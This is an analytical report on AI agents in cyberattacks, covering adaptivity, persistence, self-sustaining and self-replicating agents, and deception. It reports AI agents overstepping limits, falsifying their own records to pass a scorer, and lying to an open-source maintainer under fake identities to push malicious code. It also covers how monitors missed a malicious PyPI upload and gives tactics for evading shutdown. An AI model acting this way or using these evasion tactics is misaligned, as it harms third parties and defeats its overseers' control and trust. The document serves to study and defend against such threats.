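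Some of these choices did not help the agents get in. Tenable reports that they followed a link in a government portal's code to a documentation site, where they found the guide to the national single sign-on system (which lets one login open many services). They downloaded two sample projects and reviewed the code for flaws, but could not turn anything they found into a working exploit. They got in through more ordinary weaknesses, such as passwords based on employee numbers and a user database that required no login.

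Dream says that the agents changed tactics when something blocked them. They were probably getting around closed routes and rejected logins, which is grade 4. The dates make it unlikely that they were responding to live defenders. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* reports that the government began issuing warnings on 20 July, more than two weeks after the last wave. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has said only that its monitoring units detected the attack in July, so somebody may have intervened earlier, but no published account describes this.

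The agents may not have done all of this adapting themselves. The ministry described a hybrid of manual work and AI agents. Dream calls the attack "near-autonomous" and says the agents worked without human direction at each step, but a person could still have redirected them between waves. If so, the operation would still be at grade 4, but the agents on their own might not reach that grade.

The ministry's statement in The Straits Times confirmed that the attack happened and that agents took part. Tenable goes further and writes that the ministry confirmed a near-autonomous attack. The only evidence of how much the agents decided is Dream's reading of an archive that it declined to share with Reuters. Dream sells security to governments, so it has a commercial interest in an alarming result. Its account is still more credible than a bare claim of autonomy because it is detailed, and particularly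 because it includes the agents' failures.

The Learning Cycles don't qualify as grade 6 despite their name. The framework was reading public research about the kind of system it was targeting rather than learning from earlier victims.

### Google's reports from September to November

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described malware that could alter its behaviour while running. In a September 2026 report, a month after Dream's publication, the group said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. That report also included the six-hour campaign, so Google evidently didn't count it as fully autonomous.

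The position changed in November. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that Google's researchers had for the first time seen attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities with no person involved. They based this on a server that its operator had left open to the internet, which was running a system called exploit_agent. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, identifies the flaw the patch repaired, writes an exploit and runs it against sites that may not have installed the patch. The server also held data stolen from victims. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and one labelled the language model keys as for a "pilot", so the operator may still have been testing the system.

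Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, and TechRadar both present this as a complete autonomous attack, but Google claims only that the stages from finding the flaw to running the exploit needed no human. The server also held scripts for the stages after the break-in, including mapping internal networks, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* says only that these scripts could support later activity, so it is unclear whether an agent or a person ran them. The operator also seems to have preferred French media, entertainment and education websites, and a person presumably made that choice.

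In two months, Google went from having seen no fully autonomous pipeline to having seen one that could break in unattended. This is a real change, but it isn't evidence of an attack that ran by itself from choosing the target to the final theft.

The pipeline is also weak evidence of adaptivity, because it goes through the same stages in the same order for every patch. It writes a new exploit each time, which no worm could do, but it works from the software maker's patch and not from the victim's response. The system is highly autonomous, but its adaptivity is still unknown because none of the accounts describes what exploit_agent does when an exploit fails.

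In the November report, Google names five agentic penetration-testing frameworks: ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. Security teams use these tools to test their own networks, but attackers have also used them against other people's. The tools find and exploit fairly simple flaws and change tactics based on the target's responses. According to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026), CAIRN follows a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and Google saw it used in intrusions against targets including US aerospace organisations. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against sectors from banking to healthcare.

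A framework built this way can change routes, but an attacker may not use that ability. One attacker ran a customised version of PentAGI against organisations across Asia from late August to early October, and Google reports only reconnaissance and scanning. An analyst should grade that activity by what the attacker did with the tool, even if the tool can do more.

Google also judges that these frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity". They work very quickly but leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. This is partly because an agent that adapts by trial and error leaves a record of every failure. Google's *The evolving role of the red team* argues that the risk of detection matters more to some attackers than to others. Ransomware groups and criminals who sell access want volume, so they can tolerate an agent that is occasionally noticed. An attacker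 with one valuable target risks losing access that was hard to get.

The November report found suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with these tools, although that reasoning suggests spies would avoid them. Like Google, the groups may expect the tools to become quieter. They may also have noticed that noise doesn't hurt an attacker if nobody reacts to it in time. In Taiwan, according to the public record, the first warnings came 16 days after the attack ended.

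### Whether fast retrying counts as adaptation

Many of these operations consisted largely of trying known methods very quickly. A sceptic could say that the Morris worm did the same with a shorter list. The difference between adapting and working through a list may matter little to the victim, since a network open to one method in a thousand can be breached either way. An attacker also has less need to choose methods well when each attempt takes almost no time or money. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports the ministry's view that agents make attacks faster and cheaper by rapidly combining techniques.

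A useful way to distinguish adapting from retrying is to consider what the attacker would have done if the target had responded differently. The attacker is retrying if it would have made the same next attempt anyway, or followed a rule that its author had written for that response. It is adapting if the response would have led it to work out a different attempt. An attacker can adapt without inventing a new technique, just as a locksmith adapts by examining a lock and picking the right tool from an old set, rather than trying every key on a ring.

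In the Taiwan operation, the agents tried thousands of variations on passwords based on employee numbers. That is retrying, which a simple script can do. If the agents themselves noticed that this government based passwords on employee numbers, and built their guesses on that, they also adapted to the target. The stronger evidence of adaptation is that the framework scored its options using what it had found and dropped the poor ones. Tenable regards the operation as adaptive because the agents looked up techniques during the attack instead of carrying a fixed set. This is weaker evidence, since a program could download the latest list of exploits every hour and try them all in order without adapting to the target.

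Parallel agents can also make an attacker look more adaptive than it is. If eight agents each try a different route and the sixth gets in, the victim's logs will contain several failures followed by a success by another method, even though no agent changed its route. To tell this apart from adaptation, an analyst has to check whether the successful attempt started after the failures and used something they had revealed.

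Dream could look for this in the attackers' planning files, but most victims have only their own logs, where a long enough list of preset branches can look much like judgement. Victims can still record the lowest grade that would explain what they saw. A corrected command that fits an error peculiar to their system is good evidence of at least grade 3, because a script is unlikely to include a response to that error.

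## How long it lasts and whether it survives removal

An operation can last a long time with almost no persistence. Suppose a thief gets a town councillor's email password and reads her messages for fourteen months without installing anything. Then the council's IT staff make everyone choose a new password for unrelated reasons, and he can no longer log in.

Suppose a gang breaks into an insurance company's network, copies the customer records, plants a backdoor in a router and never comes back. A year later, the company has changed every password and replaced most of its laptops, but the backdoor still works. The operation had strong persistence even though it lasted only one afternoon.

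Neither how long an operation lasts nor whether it survives removal decides its category. The email thief's operation was a sustained intrusion even though a password change ended it, because losing access made him miss every message that arrived afterward. The gang committed a theft, and the backdoor added nothing to it.

An analyst can calculate duration from the dates the access began and ended. Persistence is harder to judge because it shows only when something threatens the access. An intruder who goes undisturbed for three years may have an excellent backdoor or may just have been lucky. Incident reports should therefore record what the access survived, such as a restart, a password change or a full clean-up, or state that nothing threatened it.

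### What dwell time measures

Security companies usually publish a different figure, dwell time, which is the time between an attacker's first access and its discovery. Mandiant calculates it every year from the intrusions it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 days the year before. Mandiant (2026) links the rise to some intruders who stay undetected for longer, often in edge devices (routers and similar machines at the border of a network), which security software typically doesn't monitor.

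The median dwell time was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The two can still differ greatly in persistence. An employer who discovers a fake employee can often end the operation by closing one account, but spies who have planted backdoors in the network equipment may still have access after the company has closed every account it knows about.

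Kutscher describes one such backdoor, BRICKSTORM, which routinely survives restarts and standard clean-ups and has gone undiscovered for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find the backdoor they can no longer tell how the intruder got in.

Dwell time mainly measures how quickly intrusions are detected, but it also depends on the attacker's objective. A ransomware gang reveals itself when it delivers the ransom note, so a short dwell time may be weak evidence of how good the victim's defences are. Median dwell time also excludes intrusions that nobody has found yet.

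Attackers in a hurry may still want persistence. According to Kutscher, ransomware groups create administrator accounts that keep working when the victim changes its passwords. Criminals who break in on behalf of other groups also need the access to last after they hand the network over. The median time before they handed it to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

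Humans did nearly all of this. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, so its figures are a baseline to compare AI agents against, not evidence about how those agents perform.

### Volt Typhoon

The US government has documented a much longer intrusion campaign by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that it attributes to the Chinese state. The main public account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies. The group broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and the agencies saw signs that it had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

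The group did this mostly without backdoors, by logging in with real users' credentials. It does not rely on malware to maintain access, according to a fact sheet hosted by IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Stolen credentials stop working when people change their passwords or leave their jobs, so the group returns to steal new ones. It probably copied one organisation's central password database from three servers over four years, and it took another's twice in nine months.

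Changing every password would have locked out the email thief at the town council. Against Volt Typhoon, it might work only until the group stole the new passwords, unless the defenders also closed the route it had used to steal the old ones. Persistence can therefore depend on the intruder regularly renewing its access, as well as on anything it leaves behind.

Between these thefts, the group did very little except study the network. The US agencies treat this inactivity as evidence of its purpose, because they would expect a spy to take information. The targets did not fit ordinary espionage either. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt essential services in a crisis or a war with the United States. Volt Typhoon is therefore a real counterpart to the hypothetical agent in the power company.

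Volt Typhoon's operators typed their commands by hand. An AI agent could probably take over the individual steps, since agents have already stolen credentials in several of the operations described above. It is much less certain that an agent could keep track of hundreds of stolen accounts for five years, or leave a network alone for months when there was nothing to do. The attack frameworks that Google observed in 2026 were fast and noisy, whereas Volt Typhoon mostly needed patience and stealth.

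### Access, infrastructure and the agent

Volt Typhoon also depended on equipment outside its victims' networks. It sent its traffic through a botnet of hijacked old routers in homes and small offices. The US government disrupted this botnet, which took away some of the group's infrastructure but did not change any passwords at victims such as power companies.

When an AI agent carries out an operation, three things can persist separately. The first is access to the victim's systems, which the victim can end by changing credentials, repairing flaws and rebuilding machines. The second is the attacker's infrastructure, such as the servers that send instructions and store stolen files, which hosting companies and the police can take down. The third is the agent itself, which needs a model, a computer to run on and some record of what it has done so far. Whoever controls the model or the computer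 can shut the agent down.

An agent that restarts without its notes may have to rediscover which machines it controls and why it compromised them. Human attackers don't have quite the same problem, because they can resume work from memory the next day.

Removing one of the three doesn't necessarily remove the others. If an AI company bans an attacker's account, the attacker loses the agent, but any backdoor the agent planted stays in the victim's network until somebody finds it. The attacker can then connect a different model to it, or use it by hand.

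The Hugging Face incident involved all three. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article based on one company's threat monitoring, describes four separate command-and-control systems that the agents built. The agents also stored their tools and stolen files in two public repositories on Hugging Face. The company recovered 510 items from these repositories. The article puts the whole campaign at about 108 hours, but the agents could run code on Hugging Face's servers for only about the last two days. OpenAI could switch off the agents themselves, but Hugging Face could not.

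AI developers also use "persistent" in its everyday sense, to describe a model that keeps working on a hard problem instead of giving up, as in OpenAI's label "highly-persistent". Such a model may try many ways into a network and then lose its access permanently at the first restart. This kind of persistence probably helps an agent regain lost access, but threat modelers should not treat a developer's description of it as evidence that the agent can survive removal.

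### The HACCA report

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of what an AI system would need to keep operating. Published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, it defines a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) as an AI system that can conduct multi-stage cyber campaigns on its own at the level of today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated attackers. A HACCA must be able to start a campaign against well-defended networks and sustain it for weeks to years without human supervision. This requires offensive skill and "operational capabilities", such as obtaining computers, coordinating many copies of itself and avoiding shutdown.

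The standard such a system must meet is set on a scale of operational capacity (OC) borrowed from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The scale ranks attackers by the resources they can devote to a single operation.

| Level | Typical attacker | People, up to | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur, over several days | 1 | $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional looking for easy opportunities, over several weeks | 1 | $10,000 |
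| OC3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | 10 | $1 million |
| OC4 | A leading state's standard operation | 100 | $10 million |
| OC5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | $1 billion |

A HACCA has to reach at least OC3, which is defined as equivalent to ten experienced hackers working for several months. The minimum is set there because attackers at this level move from taking easy opportunities to running months-long campaigns that can seriously damage a well-defended target. Operations also become useful to states at this level, for high-priority espionage, attacks on infrastructure or access prepared for a future conflict.

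The threshold is a sensible measure of seriousness, but it doesn't separate the two categories in this report, because ten skilled people can spend months on either a theft that succeeds in an afternoon or an intrusion that has to last for years. The example given of an OC3 attack is the 2021 extortion of Colonial Pipeline, which interrupted fuel supplies on the US east coast. The attackers had been in the company's network for only about a week when the ransom note appeared.

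The report's five "core tactics" are more useful for judging how long an operation can last, because each addresses a way a long operation could end.

The agent first has to *establish and maintain infrastructure*. Ee and colleagues estimate that an early HACCA would need tens to hundreds of high-end AI chips and a similar number of virtual machines for its copies to work on. It could instead use a model through an AI company's paid service, but the company could then end the whole operation by cancelling the account. An agent that runs its model on machines it controls avoids this weakness, but it has to keep those machines running, and somebody has to pay for them.

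*Coordination, command and control* lets many copies of the agent work together and share what they know. If every copy takes its instructions from one server, defenders can stop them all by taking down that server. Copies that can pass information among themselves and make decisions together could carry on after losing any one machine. Shared records also let a replacement copy continue the work of one that has been lost.

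The size of current models makes coordination difficult inside a victim's network. The files of a large open model take up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, compared with an estimated six megabytes for Volt Typhoon's malware. A HACCA would therefore probably leave a small program on the victim's machine and run its model elsewhere, so a defender who cut the connection would also cut the program off from the model. If much smaller models became good enough to make decisions on the infected machine, an intrusion could continue without outside contact.

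An agent also has to *acquire compute and financial resources*. A conventional backdoor costs almost nothing to leave in place for a year, but a language model uses computing power whenever it runs. The agent or its operator has to rent that power, buy hardware or steal access to someone else's. Ee and colleagues consider stolen cloud accounts a particularly feasible source, although the owner can close them at any time. Income from crime or paid work could let an agent continue after its operator stopped supporting it.

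The tactic of *evading detection and shutdown* contributes most directly to endurance. It protects the access, the infrastructure and the agent by delaying discovery and making defenders less likely to remove everything when they act.

Finally, *adaptation and capability improvement* is meant to keep the agent effective as its targets' defences change. The authors also see a risk in this during an operation, because a mistake while altering its own software could expose the agent. An operator might forbid such changes and send in a tested new version instead. The authors also think it implausible that an agent on the loose could gather enough computing power to train a more capable successor with current methods.

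An agent needs all five only if it works alone, either because its operator intended that or because the operator lost control of it. When an agent works for a person, the operator can set up the servers beforehand and restart the agent after a shutdown, though this leaves more evidence of who is responsible.

Much of this list concerns the attacker's survival rather than its access to any particular victim. An agent could rob a different online shop every day for two years and spend the proceeds on computing power. It would be very hard to get rid of, yet each theft would be quick. A threat model that includes HACCAs should specify whether it covers long-lived agents, long-lived intrusions, or both.

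No known system meets the definition. Ee and colleagues say HACCAs may become possible by the end of the decade, and they derive the five tactics by reasoning about what such a system would need. But attackers have begun to build tools for some of the same purposes.

### The agent that Symantec captured

On 21 October 2026 the security company Symantec published its analysis of an attack agent designed to keep itself running. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Symantec's researchers had set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service on the internet. Over the summer, an attacker mistook it for a real model and sent it the agent's complete instructions.

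The instructions described about 74 tools and allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Its task was to find vulnerable systems, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency for the operators. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) adds that the agent was then supposed to keep reinfecting the same systems. The operators called this "Skynet" mode, after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

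Like other cryptocurrency miners, the operators had a reason to want lasting access, and reinfection is a crude way to get it. It works when a victim deletes the mining software but leaves the original flaw open. Once the victim repairs that flaw, the agent has to find another. Reinfection also doesn't require much intelligence, since the Morris worm did it in 1988.

More unusually, the agent had no model of its own and was designed to run on other people's, a practice known as LLMjacking. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), this leaves the model's owner with the bill, hides the operators' identity and spares them the bans an AI company would impose. The agent also had tools for finding more unprotected models and leaked keys. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes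 Symantec's conclusion that the design was "meant to sustain itself, with each compromise capable of funding the next".

An agent that lost access to a model on someone else's server would have a fair chance of finding another, because many are unprotected. Infobae cites a count from early 2026 of 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machines. Many probably host models too weak to run an intrusion. But between March and May, the security company Zenity Labs detected three operators taking over exposed AI servers, one of whom aimed an attack tool at a French auction site.

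All of this is evidence of what the operators wanted. The honeypot recorded the instructions but did not execute any of the agent's tools, so the researchers never saw the agent infect or reinfect a machine. TechRadar still describes the agent as having installed mining software and stolen credentials, though it acknowledges that Symantec's report gives no number of victims. The operators presumably sent the same instructions to real models, but how well those models followed them is unknown. A limit of 100,000 steps in a prompt doesn't mean that any model could stay on task for that many steps.

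### Agents that copy themselves

An agent could also try to survive by copying itself to other machines, so that switching off one of them would not stop it. To do this, it would need the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. An agent built on a company's closed model would have to steal them, unless its operator had already supplied them.

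In one experiment in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an agent had to identify the model and software it was running on, set up the same combination on a second machine, and start the copy to check that it worked. The researchers gave the agent a username, a password and full administrator rights, so it did not have to break in.

A harder experiment used a chain of machines in different places. Each ran a web application with a different kind of vulnerability, which the agent had to exploit to get in. The agent also passed its own instructions to the copy, which then had to attack the next machine, so one launch could set off the whole chain without further human involvement.

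This goes well beyond copying a file, but conditions on the internet are much less favourable than in the test. The agent was told that it was in an isolated test environment and that every target had been deliberately made exploitable. An agent outside the laboratory would have to find vulnerable machines powerful enough to run its model, and it couldn't assume that a way in existed. It might then have to move hundreds of gigabytes unnoticed.

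The experiments also tested whether a copy would start. For endurance, it matters more whether the copy is still running a week later, after an administrator has noticed the server's chips are unexpectedly busy overnight. Testing this would require defenders who look for the copies and delete them.

In RepliBench, a 2025 evaluation cited by Ee and colleagues, agents could rent servers through cloud companies' standard interfaces, but they failed every identity check and struggled with even moderately realistic security measures. Newer models may do better. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that in AISI's July 2026 test, both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A CAPTCHA is a much weaker barrier than a check of identity documents, so this is only modest evidence that agents could now obtain servers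 by themselves.

### What has been observed so far

Agents have planted ways back into real networks, according to Dream's report on the operation against Taiwan. Fidelis Security cites an analysis of the extortion operation JADEPUFFER by the security company Sysdig, which concluded that a single agent had established persistence, stolen credentials, moved between machines and destroyed data. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) cautions that the claim of a ransomware attack run end to end by an AI agent rests on one vendor's report.

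Even if both accounts are right, they show only that an agent can install a foothold, not that it can keep one after a defender tries to remove it.

Only one attempt by an agent to recover something it had lost is well documented. During AISI's July test, GitHub suspended accounts that the agents had been using. Herald Business reports that an agent then posed as a human and appealed to have them reinstated. The agent was trying to regain part of the attack's infrastructure, not access to a victim. The attempt matters because nobody had told the agent to make it. Herald Business's report doesn't establish that the appeal worked.

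Werner, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, makes a stronger claim in his opinion article *When the attacker has no human left to catch*. He writes that the infrastructure in the Hugging Face attack moved by itself to stay ahead of attempts to take it down. That would be an example of an agent's infrastructure surviving removal, but he offers no evidence for it. He also describes the machines as short-lived, in which case the agents would have had to keep moving even if nobody had tried to take the infrastructure down.

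The rest of an autonomous sustained intrusion is still a projection. Nobody has publicly documented an AI agent keeping access to a real victim for months, getting back in after a competent clean-up, or paying for its own computing power over a long period. Self-copying agents have worked only in test networks, and Symantec's agent is known only from its instructions.

The lack of a documented case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because agents capable of running large parts of an operation are recent and intrusions of this kind take a long time to discover. The median dwell time for espionage is 122 days, so half of the espionage intrusions that began in July 2026 would still have been undiscovered at the end of October. An intrusion that stayed hidden as long as BRICKSTORM has would not be discovered until the summer of 2027. By then, a victim that keeps its logs for 90 days would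 have no record of the break-in and might be unable to tell whether a person or an agent had carried it out.

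## Who is deceived, and for what purpose

A backdoor like BRICKSTORM can stay hidden for a year because it sits on equipment that nobody monitors. Some intruders instead stay hidden by deceiving people. Threat models often put both under "evasion", although deceiving a technician takes different abilities from hiding from one.

Stealth means avoiding notice. Suppose an intruder copies a hospital's staff list at three in the morning from a server whose logs nobody reads. The hospital's technicians may wrongly assume their network is safe, but the intruder did nothing to make them think so.

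Tactical deception is one false message that gets an attacker past one person or one check. For example, an intruder phones a hospital's help desk, claims to be a nurse who has lost her phone, and gets a new password. The help desk only has to believe the lie until it issues the password, so the deception succeeds even if the real nurse complains the next day.

The earlier definition of strategic deception, creating false beliefs to advance an objective, needs narrowing to distinguish it from tactical deception. In strategic deception, the false beliefs have to last because a larger objective depends on them. Suppose the technicians notice strange traffic. To keep them from investigating, the intruder writes to them as their software supplier, explains the traffic as a planned update, and sends a matching maintenance schedule. The intruder then answers their questions for two months, during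 which one inconsistent answer could end the operation.

Logging in with a stolen password is a borderline case, but it fits better under stealth than deception because the server checks only whether the password is correct. Deception requires the attacker to make a false claim that a person or program has to evaluate. A mail server that accepts a stolen password does treat the intruder as the real user, which resembles being deceived. But if that counted, nearly every intrusion would be deceptive, and the property could not be used to tell intrusions apart.

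### Victims, third parties and investigators

Attackers may deceive the victim, as with the hospital's help desk, but they also need things from third parties who have no connection with the target. For example, they may need websites to accept them as human customers. iTnews reports that in AISI's July test GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six providers of internet services and defeated four CAPTCHAs to do so. A third party can also be a program. According to the summary of AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces, a Mythos 5 agent wrote a fake automated message for the next AI agent to read, describing its code as approved and waiting to be merged.

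Investigators are a separate audience because the attacker may want them to blame somebody else. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code resembling the work of North Korean hackers, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Planting a false clue goes further than using an anonymity network such as Tor, which can hide the origin of an attack without pointing to anyone. A government that believes the clue may retaliate against the wrong country. Planting one also takes little effort. The Russian comments on the exploit_agent server probably reflect its operator's language, but anyone with a translation program could have written them.

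### When the agent misleads its own operator

An agent can also give false information to the people who run or test it. Threat models usually treat attackers and their tools as one side and assume the operator knows what the tools are doing. If an agent's reports may be false, the operator may not know whom it is attacking or whether it has stopped.

Criminals can get false information from their own agents. In the GTG-1002 operation, Claude claimed to have credentials that did not work, apparently by mistake, and the operators lost some time. The problem is worse for a company whose own agent attacks an outsider during ordinary work or a test, because the company is the one that has to notice and intervene. Its threat model therefore has to include the agent as a possible source of false information. If the agent says it stayed within its assignment, the company should check that against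 records the agent cannot change.

Wijk and colleagues found that some agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the falsification they saw was "small scale". The low rate is only partly reassuring, because a reader does not know in advance whether a given transcript was altered.

An agent can give its overseer a false belief without intending to. In a separate incident, which Anthropic assessed in September, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It had said repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later found that new monitors, which check a model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the incident because this reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at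 stake. Other safeguards that Anthropic tested, including one that blocks harmful actions as they happen, would have caught it. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal what it had done.

In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behave better. Training may have improved, or the models may detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, its evaluators will expect better behaviour than they get after release, even if the model was not trying to deceive them.

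This also matters outside laboratories, because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks without supervision (AISI, 2026). The agent's own account of such a task may be the only one that anybody reads.

### AISI's July runs

The best-documented case of an AI agent deceiving a stranger comes from the July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI found 19 unsanctioned internet actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

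These figures don't give a rate of deception. Some of the 19 actions deceived nobody. In one, an agent publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. AISI also notes that the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent carried out the attempted supply-chain attack described earlier. It had wrongly concluded that the open-source project belonged to the network it was supposed to break into, so it researched the maintainers and disguised its malicious code as a fix. It used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, including one that posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. It also emailed the maintainers under invented names.

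Then a GitHub user warned publicly that the code contained malware. The agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. According to The Record, the agent also said the malicious content had been included by accident and arranged more fake endorsements. It timed one endorsement to read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to AISI's summary of the model's reasoning, which Willison reproduces. The agent then used its first account to thank the second for its verification. It also considered starting again under a new identity.

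The maintainer refused the code, and the agent eventually ran out of time. Human caution prevented a worse result, though AISI says that in several cases it only narrowly did so. The person who suspected malware ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. It also had no instruction to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), because AISI had not previously thought that models with alignment training needed one.

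### Strategy, imitation, error or reward

AISI's wording varies in strength. In its report, AISI refers to "potentially deceptive behaviours", but also describes goal-directed deception that emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. The word "deception" is hard to apply partly because it normally implies an intention to mislead, and researchers disagree about whether a language model can have one.

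Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, define deception without reference to intention. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief at odds with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. They call it sustained deception when the receiver's beliefs keep diverging from reality over many steps, to the sender's advantage. Leaving out intention makes deception easier to investigate, but investigators still have to establish what the model took to be true, because the definition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's.

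The same false statement can have at least three other causes. Chen and colleagues list imitation of training data and badly specified rewards among the sources of deceptive behaviour, and they distinguish deception from hallucination, where a model produces false content without gaining anything. The proposed tests in this table build on those distinctions.

| Explanation | What the agent is doing | Evidence that would favour it |
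|---|---|---|
| Error | Repeating something it has got wrong | Its mistakes go in every direction, including ones that hurt the task, and stop when it sees better evidence |
| Imitation | Reproducing what attackers do in its training texts, or playing the part the task suggests | The same false claims appear whether or not they help, and disappear when nobody presents the task as hacking |
| Narrow reward-seeking | Doing whatever gets the task marked as complete | False claims appear only where they affect the score, and stop when the truth would score as well |
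| Strategic deception | Keeping a false belief alive because its objective depends on it | Its reasoning contains the true facts, and its story changes to answer doubts |

The agent in AISI's test controlled both accounts, so it had all the information it needed to know that no independent person had checked the code. Inventing the reviewer therefore could not have been a mistake. The claim of independent review would have been false even if the maintainer had been a simulated character.

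The evidence is mixed on whether the agent thought the maintainer was real. According to iTnews, the agent wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. If it believed that, its lies were more like bluffing in a game than defrauding a stranger.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt such sincerity. In this follow-up study, mentioned earlier, Mythos 5 would agree that an attack would harm real people and then attack anyway. Other companies' models showed the same pattern less strongly. The study therefore recommends that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes everything as a simulation.

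Imitation is harder to rule out. The agent was working on a hacking challenge, and manipulating people is a standard part of hacking, so its training texts must contain many examples. The agent adapted its story to events, including a public accusation it could not have planned for, but a good imitation of a con artist would do that too. Researchers could test for imitation by rerunning the agent in a situation where lying would not help it. The replays by AISI and Anthropic mainly varied what the model knew about its targets and the possible harm, which addresses a different question.

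The case for narrow reward-seeking is stronger, since AISI concludes that the agent did all of this to complete the task. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the manipulation was a severe form of dishonesty, which it had never seen in an internal evaluation. Anthropic also said that the model had no goals of its own. It has an interest in saying so, but AISI's account of the motive agrees. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

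Anthropic's replays fit this reading. When researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that it could harm real people, the share of runs in which it attacked fell from 83 to 13 percent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent if it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum", meaning that the model came to believe from its own progress notes that its approach was already approved. A settled plan to deceive people would not explain why an early warning made so much difference.

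AISI's edits, by contrast, did not lower the attack rate, although Kumari reports that AISI also told the model that its actions could cause harm. Anthropic's result may therefore depend on how it worded the warning or on where in the transcript the replays began.

Deception can be strategic even when it serves only narrow reward-seeking, and the AISI case is probably an example. The agent maintained a false belief and repaired it when somebody challenged it, which is how strategic deception works, but it did so only to get the flag. A threat model should record both the strategic deception and its narrow purpose, because the same skill would serve a criminal's larger objective equally well.

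The falsified records in the Hugging Face incident can also be read as either strategic deception or narrow reward-seeking. The agents worked for days to make their conduct look legitimate to whoever checked it, which suggests strategy. But they did this to pass an automated scorer's check that OpenAI had never implemented. The evidence fits narrow reward-seeking better, and it does not establish that the agents wanted to mislead OpenAI's staff about anything beyond their scores.

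In the PyPI incident, error is a more plausible explanation, because Mythos 5 said throughout that it was in a simulation. To test this, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same outputs, one at a time and without context, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. An honestly confused model's answers should not depend on who will see them, but Anthropic found that the model's answers were inconsistent in general, and its internal activity provided only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. Anthropic settles on "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, which is worse than an ordinary mistake but not a demonstrated lie.

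### Why deception is a separate property

A long operation doesn't necessarily involve more deception than a short one. A thief can trick a help desk into resetting a password and be gone within the hour. Volt Typhoon kept access to some networks for years, and nothing in the public account suggests it had to keep persuading anyone of a false story.

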